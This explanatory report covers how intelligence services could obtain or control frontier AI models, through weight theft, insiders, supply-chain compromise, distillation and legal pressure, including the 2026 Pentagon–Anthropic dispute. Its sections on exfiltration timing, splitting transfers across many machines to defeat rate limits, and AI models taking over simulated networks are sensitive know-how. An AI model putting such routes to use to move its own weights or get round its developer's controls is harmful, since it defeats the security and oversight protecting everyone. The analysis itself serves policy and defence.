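# Intelligence services taking control of powerful AI systems, and the power this could give a state over people

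## What does it mean for an intelligence service to take control of an AI system?

An intelligence service takes control of an AI system when it gains the power to run the system, direct its use, change how it behaves or keep it from others, without the free consent of the company that built it. This can happen through theft, a legal order or a takeover of the company. The systems discussed here are frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. A few private companies make them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, while Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot release cheaper, increasingly capable models.

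An intelligence service is a state body that gathers information or acts in secret. Some recruit human sources, as the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) does. Others intercept communications and break codes, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ do. In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through a service that the company controls, running a version inside a government network, or receiving one for security testing. A company can switch off a service it sells, but it has far less control over a version that runs on the agency's own machines.

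### What a frontier model consists of

The core of an AI system is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on text and other data. Anyone who has this file and enough computers can run the model, and nobody at the company can then see the requests or stop them. Developers therefore guard the file. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra lists encrypting checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, among the company's security measures.

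Taking the weights also leaves most of the safeguards behind. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several layers of protection against misuse. Training makes the model refuse harmful requests, separate programs called classifiers watch for abuse as it happens, and the company searches for abusers afterwards. Only the trained refusals are in the weights. The rest runs at OpenAI and would stay there. The refusals also sometimes fail. When OpenAI tested Astra on its own set of jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards) for hacking requests, the model refused 91.5% of them.

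A model's weights do nothing without computers to run them, and with few computers they make a weaker system. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, found that an Anthropic model was still improving when it reached the testers' limit of 100 million tokens (chunks of text) per attempt. Chips are also harder to copy than files, and few firms supply them. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026 and that three companies control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. An agency that took only a data centre would have no frontier model, but it could run a weaker one there and stop the previous tenant from using the site.

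The staff know how the training went, what failed and how to make the next version. This makes them valuable even to an agency that can steal the weights, because stolen weights become outdated as the developer improves the model. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, found that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often at a simulated attack as the first version the institute tested in April. A thief who took the first version would have missed that improvement. An agency that gains only the people gains their knowledge, which spies know how to collect. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer writing in a personal capacity, urges that every case officer learn enough about AI to recognise useful information on model security, training data and performance.

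Whoever sets an AI system's safeguards decides who gets which of its abilities. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced hacking skills to a small group of testers at first, then to more defenders, and to apply stricter limits to accounts it judges risky. An agency that could dictate those settings could keep the model's full abilities for itself and leave everyone else with a weaker version, without needing access to the weights.

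### Four kinds of control

Having a copy of a model is the most complete kind of control and, for weaker models, the easiest to get. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) explains that developers of open-weight models let anyone download and modify the weights, so any intelligence service can get a copy. It is less clear how much capability a service gives up by using one of these models instead of a frontier model. In the AI Security Institute's tests on hacking tasks, open-weight models trailed the frontier by less than the six to ten months the institute had measured in 2025, though it cautioned that this might not hold for the latest jumps in ability. With a closed model, a service might gain access without getting a copy. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) relayed an unconfirmed suspicion that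 a China-linked group had accessed Anthropic's Mythos 5, which would not necessarily mean that anyone had taken the weights.

An agency can also control how a model is used while the company keeps the weights. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, tried this in early 2026, in a dispute with Anthropic over who decides what its Claude model may do. According to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic make Claude available for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*).

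Changing a model's behaviour is subtler, since its users may not notice. An agency that could retrain a widely used model could tilt its answers on politics or give it a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. The US Congress has legislated on a mild form of this. According to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, an entry in ETO AGORA's database of AI laws, the annual defence act denies the intelligence community authority over alterations of models for viewpoint bias.

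A government can deny an AI system to others without being able to run it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled them for everyone, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). The German broadcaster DW noted that US export controls had until then mainly covered chips and other hardware. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

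That episode also shows that an agency can use a model without controlling its supply. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some of the NSA's own staff were among those who lost access when another arm of the same government cut it off. An agency with its own copy of the model and its own computers would have kept working. Any service that comes to depend on a commercial model therefore has a reason to want more control over it than a subscription provides.

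### How intelligence services differ from other state bodies

In *The ethical problems of ‘intelligence–AI’*, Bellaby (2024) argues that intelligence services differ from other public bodies that might want a frontier model. They have the legal authority, infrastructure and institutional drive to collect more data than any private AI company, and unlike a company, they have the coercive power of the state behind them. Their secrecy also blocks most of the oversight proposed for AI elsewhere, because nobody can challenge a use they have never heard of. By contrast, courts, auditors and journalists can see roughly what a health ministry or a tax office does, and people harmed by its decisions usually know that somebody made them.

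The law often lets intelligence services compel help as well. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers serve notices on communications companies, which may not disclose them. A company under such an order cannot simply tell its customers about it.

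An intelligence service's data matter as much as its secrecy. Services already gather more than their analysts can read, and Bellaby describes one forecasting programme, EMBERS, that can take in up to 2,000 messages a second. Until recently, the shortage of readers protected people whose messages had been collected, but an AI model that can read those messages removes the shortage.

The United States already sorts AI models with weak scrutiny. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government early access, for up to 30 days, to "covered frontier models", those with advanced hacking ability. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out any compulsory licence. But the NSA assigns the "covered" label using a classified test, and developers might not learn the result. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes a post by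 Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a public ranking of models by hacking ability would help criminals choose which to use. But the NSA also wants to use the products it is grading. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raised a related concern about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the civilian body that tests frontier models, had been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

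Kosiba says a human will always "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complies with the law. But that human works for the agency, and outsiders have few ways to verify those checks.

### Why the services want these systems now

Breaking into other people's computers is a large part of a signals agency's work, and in 2026 the best AI models became good at it. The AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, the institute reported that a newer version had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and had also solved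 a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first network in 3 of 10 attempts.

Nobody was defending these networks, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows only that a model can take over a small, badly protected network once somebody has given it access. AISI considered it an open question whether a model could do the same to a ministry with a competent security team.

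OpenAI has some evidence that its model Astra can break into harder targets. On 1 September 2026 it rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI says that in expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them together so that opening a single file let it run commands on the host computer. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI assigned the rating itself, and it has commercial reasons to call its product powerful as well as reasons to call it safe. But an outside test points the same way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested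 the model on current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws, and found that it solved 63% of the easy tasks, compared with 14% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On medium tasks the rise was smaller, from 15% to 30%.

Signals agencies look for unknown flaws, and finding them used to take scarce experts. Defense One, citing *The New York Times*, reports that the NSA is using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The claim that Mythos had broken into the NSA's own classified systems, which spread widely in June, deserves less weight. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that the journalist who had quoted a senator on the matter said the line had lost crucial context as it spread on social media.

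Intelligence services also make and break codes. In December 2026 the NSA and two other US bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. Their joint statement, quoted in Matishak and Martin (2026), *Feds*, added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA nevertheless told the operators of its most sensitive networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption, because intelligence agencies store encrypted messages that they cannot yet read, in the hope of reading them later (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*).

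An agency does not need to wait for a model made for hacking. *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, an article in The Decoder, reports that AISI regards hacking skills as a by-product of models generally getting better at programming and working unaided. If that is right, every new frontier model will interest intelligence services, whatever its maker intended.

### Advantage over rivals and mastery over people

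People who worry about all this make two claims, and the evidence for one is much better than for the other.

The weaker claim is that the holder of a powerful AI system gains an advantage over rivals by breaking into more networks, reading more of what it collects and catching more foreign spies. Mulligan gives the example of following a trained intelligence officer, which used to take several teams with vehicles and a great deal of waiting, so only the most capable services could do it regularly. Cameras, face recognition and software that detects unusual movements now make it cheap. He also sees limits, since a spy who leaves a message in a discarded paper cup looks like someone dropping litter. And he expects technical collection to become cheap for everybody, which would reduce the advantage.

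The stronger claim is that whoever holds the system could make other people obey as slaves obey an owner. A slave obeys because the owner can watch and punish them, and no court would hear their complaint. The fear is that AI could put a government, or a few people inside one, in that position over a whole population. Stead and Hobbs give three conditions for this: AI must enable a small group to acquire power, the group must use that power to disempower most people, and the result must become "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". The hacking results are relevant to the first condition but hardly at all to the other two, because being able to take over a company's network does not show that a model can make the company's employees do anything.

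AI can give a state an advantage over its rivals or power over its own citizens without giving it both. Advantage over rivals depends on the gap between one side's system and the other's, so a government whose model is a year behind poses little threat to the NSA. The same model may be enough to control that government's own citizens when a security apparatus stands behind it, because they have no police, army or store of intercepted messages of their own. Conversely, a service with the best model in the world might read foreign ministries' mail for years and leave its own population as free as before, so long as judges can still rule against it and officials can still refuse an order.

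## How could a foreign service obtain a frontier model?

A foreign service can obtain a frontier model in two broad ways. It can copy the weights from the developer's machines, with the help of hackers, insiders or suppliers. Or it can query the model from outside and train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. The recent public cases involve employees accused of taking secrets other than weights, and companies accused of distillation. These cases are a poor guide to how safe the weights are, because intelligence services try to leave no trace, and a developer may not notice a theft that leaves its own copy in place.

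### Attack routes and security levels

Much of the discussion of this problem uses a framework from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The study lists 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, up to a military takeover of the building that holds them. It sorts these into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking, such as running unauthorised code or stealing passwords. The other five are attacks specific to AI; eavesdropping and access to isolated networks; physical intrusion; attacks through suppliers; and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired.

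The experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely five classes of attacker would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company with basic defences. By their ratings, eight methods are probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of state services, so a company that prepares only for criminals would remain vulnerable to those eight. The experts agreed much less about states than about weaker attackers, so the ratings for states are the least certain.

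RAND matched the five classes of attacker with five security levels (SL):

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, logs of access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
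| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. The main difficulty is that developers earn money by letting customers reach their models over the internet, while SL5 requires them to cut the stored weights off from the internet and build new hardware for the copies that serve customers. Some of the experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

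Outsiders cannot easily tell which level a company has reached. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a stricter security standard, but the standard was not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company. Its aim was therefore closer to SL3 than to SL4. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels to set targets, not to report whether the company has met them. In October 2026 OpenAI described its security programme as designed to protect against threats "from insider risks to cybercriminals to nation states", according to Quinn, in *Saudi OpenAI employee charged with bugging ChatGPT owner's headquarters*. OpenAI did not name a level or cite an outside test in that statement.

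*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study from the same organisation, is similarly cautious. It says that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, and that the two highest levels might require government support. On this evidence, a leading state that made stealing a particular model a top priority would have a good chance of succeeding.

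All of this assumes a foreign attacker working in secret. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose own intelligence services use state power domestically.

### Breaking in through the network

An intruder who wants the weights usually has to get into a company machine, obtain the credentials of someone who works with the weights, and then move a very large file out without setting off an alarm. Defenders can stop the theft at any of these steps, which is why the higher security levels require several independent layers of defense.

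Attackers often get in through an employee's own device, and this has happened even at security firms. RAND gives the example of LastPass, which stores passwords for its customers. Its breach began with an outdated media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the program had been available for more than two years. In another case, attackers put spyware on the iPhones of staff at Kaspersky, a security company.

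Public cases probably understate the danger. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Such intruders also tend to stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them, so a developer that has found no intruder has only weak evidence that there is none.

AI has probably changed the odds of stealing a model since 2024, when the experts disagreed sharply about which attackers had a large stock of unknown flaws to exploit. OpenAI says its model Astra can now find such flaws, and an agency with a similar model could use it to try to steal the next one. The developer has the same tool first, so the outcome depends largely on whether it can repair its systems faster than others learn to attack them.

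### How long the file takes to copy

Defenders have an advantage in guarding a model's weights because the weights take much longer to copy than a password or a memo. If a model has 1.05 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, the file is 8.4 trillion bits. Copying it would take about 23 hours at 100 million bits a second, or about 97 days at one million bits a second.

A thief who needs 23 hours to copy the weights could start on a Saturday morning and finish before anybody returned to work. A 97-day transfer has to go unnoticed throughout, and if the defenders cut the connection halfway through, the thief is left with half of the model's weights, which are of little use. Storing each parameter in half a byte would shorten the transfer to about 49 days, though it usually makes a model somewhat worse.

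RAND includes hardware-enforced limits on the rate of outgoing data in SL4, and reports a heated debate about them. Some experts considered them an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Some arithmetic helps to explain the disagreement. A model normally outputs text, which takes up little space. At roughly four bytes per token, a one-megabit connection carries about 31,000 tokens a second, which is plenty for one machine answering questions. But a popular service runs on many machines, and a thief who controlled 1,000 of them, each with its own one-megabit connection, could split the file between them and finish in under two and a half hours. The limit works if it applies to the total across every path out of the data centre, but a popular service needs a lot of capacity on those paths.

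A thief can also steal the weights without using the network, because a file of about a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive. SL4 therefore also bans portable devices near the machines that store the weights.

### Insiders

A developer has to let some of its staff work with the weights, and the experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Some insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Developers can ease this conflict with software that lets more people work on the model without being able to copy the weights.

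Such software does not protect what employees know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examine how companies could guard "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. Insights are also small enough for somebody to give away in a conversation or by leaving a screen visible, which no limit on outgoing data will catch. The study lists 44 ways of obtaining them, and its participants rated human intelligence as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, where each employee learns only part of the whole, but this hinders research because researchers make progress by discussing their work.

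According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, but they did not contain a model. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors alleged that he had an intern use his Google identity card so that he would appear to be at the office while he was in China.

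In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). He found too little evidence that, during the months of the uploads, Ding knew or intended that they would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors had Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China match the international level of computing infrastructure, but he applied in late 2023, months after the uploads.

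The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. This was above the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought did not reflect the seriousness of the theft (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

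Ding's case is good evidence that an employee can spend most of a year removing valuable secrets from a well-defended company, though it does little to show that a foreign service was directing him. But a service would not have needed to recruit him in advance, because it could have approached his Chinese company once the secrets were there.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device hidden behind a television in a conference room used by its executives. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national, on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications. The charge remains unproven. OpenAI said it had no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data, according to the Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The company called the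 device sophisticated, but the FBI's complaint identifies it as a small circuit board that anyone can buy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device*.

Prosecutors initially stressed Alfozan's connections with Saudi Arabia. They said he had used an internal OpenAI tool to ask about meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with HUMAIN, a state AI company, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. They also said a member of the royal family had been trying to recruit him for a Saudi AI project. He, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, and the Saudi consulate offered to pay his bail. His lawyers answered that his wife's right to stay in the United States was running out, that he was about to begin parental leave, and that he had travelled between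 the two countries 20 times in five years. They said the electronic devices investigators found at his home monitored the heating, the water and the cat's litter box. Judge Alex Tse kept him in custody on 19 October as a flight risk, according to Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*.

A month later prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan was a spy, a thief of trade secrets or an agent of another state. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond (Compton, 2026, *Saudi national accused of bugging OpenAI executive conference room to be freed*). "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

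The prosecution is still suspicious. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them from meetings at OpenAI, and trade-secret material on his computer (Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*). An engineer may have such material for his work, so having it doesn't show that he stole it. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory". The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

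Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, cited the case when he warned of commercial and state espionage, but he did not say a state was behind it, according to Asianet Newsable. If the allegations are true, the device threatened OpenAI's plans and research more than its model weights. Investigators believe it had been in place for about two days when OpenAI found it. SL3 already includes regular sweeps for unauthorised devices, which cost far less than isolating a data centre.

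### Suppliers and secretly owned vendors

An attacker who cannot break into a company directly may be able to reach it through its supply chain. RAND lists three such routes: the services and equipment a developer uses, the outside code it builds into its software, and vendors who hold information about it. SL3 therefore requires a developer to watch its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russia's foreign intelligence service had used such a route, hiding malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. About 18,000 customers received the update, and the spies then chose which of them to break into.

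A service can go further and own the supplier. Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold governments cipher machines for encrypting diplomatic and military messages. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it for about $5.75 million. The company sold machines to more than 120 countries over its lifetime, and many of these customers received versions with deliberately weakened encryption. American and German codebreakers could then read messages that the senders believed were secure. The BND left the partnership in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. *The Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF first reported the full story in February 2020.

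The operation lasted because customers could not easily check what they were buying. The output of a weakened cipher machine still looks like nonsense, and few buyers had mathematicians good enough to find the flaw. Switzerland's neutrality also made the company look safe. Most of its staff did not know who owned it, including Hans Bühler, a salesman whom Iran arrested in 1992 and held for nine months on suspicion of spying.

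An intelligence service could do something similar with a company that labels training data, maintains data centres or tests security for AI developers. It could also invest and use its position to ask for information or access. RAND lists this kind of pressure as an attack vector, and SL4 requires developers to vet investors and others with influence over the company.

Crypto AG's machines did not have to send anything to the CIA, because customers transmitted their own messages and the NSA was already intercepting them. A covertly owned vendor inside an AI developer, however, would have to get a terabyte of weights out. Covert ownership is therefore better suited to collecting insights, or to reading what customers ask a model, than to stealing the model itself. The exception is a vendor that runs the model on its own machines, as a cloud provider does, because it may already have the weights.

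Models have leaked before after developers shared them with outsiders. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and points to models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta had shared its model with approved researchers, and Mistral had shared its model with a customer.

### Distillation

A foreign service can use distillation to copy some of a strong model's abilities without breaking into the developer's systems or taking the weights. It sends the model a large number of requests, saves the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. If the requests are programming problems, the new model picks up some of the stronger model's programming skill, including its way of working through a problem if the answers show it.

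In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach without arousing suspicion, so a company trying to detect such a campaign has to look for similar behavior across thousands of accounts.

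These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic also has the account records, which outsiders cannot check. None of the three companies had publicly answered the allegations when TechInformed reported on them. The White House addressed the subject in an April 2026 memorandum.

Whether this was theft is also disputed. Anthropic itself describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate way for developers to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) summarised the accusation as a violation of corporate law, but the breaches Anthropic named in its statement were of its terms of service and regional restrictions. The accusation also does not establish that an intelligence service was involved, since all three companies had commercial reasons to improve their products. Under China's National Intelligence Law, however, a service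 could ask them for help afterwards and so benefit from a campaign it had not organised.

If the average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 16 billion. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 900 times as many. Distilling Claude's answers could not replace that initial training, but it could improve a model that already had it by supplying good examples of difficult work that experts would otherwise spend a long time writing.

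### What a stolen copy offers and a distilled one does not

A stolen copy has every ability the original had on the day of the theft, and the thief can retrain it to remove any refusals still built into the weights. A distilled model picks up only the abilities that showed in the original's answers, and only as well as the copier's own model could learn them. How much carries over varies by skill, and the copier may not discover the gaps until the model fails at a task.

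For an intelligence service, the difference is greatest with dangerous abilities. A model that refuses to attack a network provides no examples of attacking one. Jailbreaks would produce some answers, but collecting many of them would expose the accounts to the company's monitoring. If a developer reserves those abilities for a small group of approved testers, a distiller would first have to get into that group.

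Distillation has its own advantages. The people involved risk losing some accounts, whereas a spy inside the company risks prison. The operator can repeat the process with each new version for as long as new accounts keep working. Its engineers also know the resulting model's design because they built it.

A state that steals a model's weights still needs computers to run it. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a hacking attempt that used 100 million tokens, the limit in the AI Security Institute's tests, would cost at most $500. Newer models may be more expensive to run, but even at ten times the price, a single operation would be cheap for any intelligence service. Reading everybody's messages would cost far more. At the same rate, processing a billion messages a day, at 100 tokens each, would cost up to $500,000 a day.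 A rich state could pay that if it could get the chips. A poorer state, or one under export controls, might be able to use a frontier model only on selected targets.

It also needs engineers who can make the model run well. RAND considers the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, easier to steal than the weights and perhaps possible to infer from them. Running the model for many users at once also requires, among other things, software that spreads the work over thousands of chips. Ding took trade secrets of this kind from Google. They would be of limited use to a service without a model, but much more useful once it had stolen the weights from somebody else.

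A stolen model is a single version, and its developer will usually release a better one within months. A service that can accept being somewhat behind the frontier might do better to download an open-weight model, which avoids the risks of theft. Theft makes more sense for a service that wants a particular ability before its rivals have it, or that wants to reduce another country's lead. To keep up, it would have to steal again, so an intruder who stays inside the network or an insider who keeps their job is more useful than the first copy.

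## How can a government take control of a model made in its own country?

A government can gain control of a model made in its own country without breaking in, because the developer must obey its laws and usually wants its business. The government's mildest power is to refuse to buy unless the developer accepts certain terms, as any large customer can. The most severe is nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership or full control of the company. The table lists the main powers in order of severity.

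| Power | What the state can obtain | What it cannot obtain this way |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase terms | Use of the model within the contract | Anything the seller refuses to sell |
| Exclusion from contracts | Pressure on the developer, and a warning to its rivals | Use of the excluded model |
| Export control | A say over who may use the model | A copy of the model |
| Equity stake | Votes, information or vetoes, depending on the terms | Daily direction of the company, unless the stake is very large |
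| Compelled access | The service, data or changes that a particular law covers | Ownership of the model |
| Nationalisation | The weights, the company's computers and its contracts | The loyalty of the staff |

In 2026 the US government used purchase terms, exclusion and export control against Anthropic, and it threatened to compel access.

### The contract terms in dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The fullest public account of what followed is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). After supplying the model, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Its usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited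 mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not technically enforce either limit, so it relied entirely on the contract.

The Pentagon had therefore already bought a working model outside its developer's control, which is much of what a seizure would give it. It lacked the legal right to use the model for every purpose, and it had no guarantee of getting the next version.

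In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that all of its contracts for buying AI include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

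Anthropic limited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because it thought the model was not yet reliable enough, and a mistake could have grave consequences. It also limited use for surveillance, arguing that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found these limits unacceptable.

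The Pentagon replied that it planned to do neither. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say in its operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. The court understood this as an offer of flexibility, but an officer in the middle of an operation could reasonably see it as a danger.

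Even if the law already forbade mass surveillance, Anthropic had a reason to want a contract that forbade it too. The executive branch is the first to interpret surveillance law, and often does so in secret, so a company that relies on the word "lawful" accepts interpretations it may never see. Signing the two limits would have given Anthropic grounds to end the service whenever the two sides disagreed about what counted as surveillance, so the Pentagon could object to them even if it had no plans to do what they prohibited.

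On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The California judge later pointed out that the Pentagon would be treating Anthropic as essential to national security under the Act, but as a threat to it under the designation. A government can depend on a supplier it distrusts, so the two measures are compatible, but since Hegseth threatened both in the same meeting, the government was probably looking for whichever threat would work.

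Anthropic refused on 26 February.

### Exclusion, and two courts

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this could have left Anthropic without the computing capacity it rents from Amazon and Google, because both companies also sell to the Pentagon. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this part of the order.

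The formal designations followed in early March, under two statutes. Congress wrote the older one because it feared in 2010 that a globalised IT industry had left the Pentagon's systems and networks open to attack. That statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under FASCSA, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

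Michael had set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic wanted terms stricter than the law, that it might disable or alter Claude during a war, and that it had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press accounts, which Anthropic gave the court, that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the executive's question had left the Pentagon unsure whether Anthropic would "cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the contractor's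 use of Claude.

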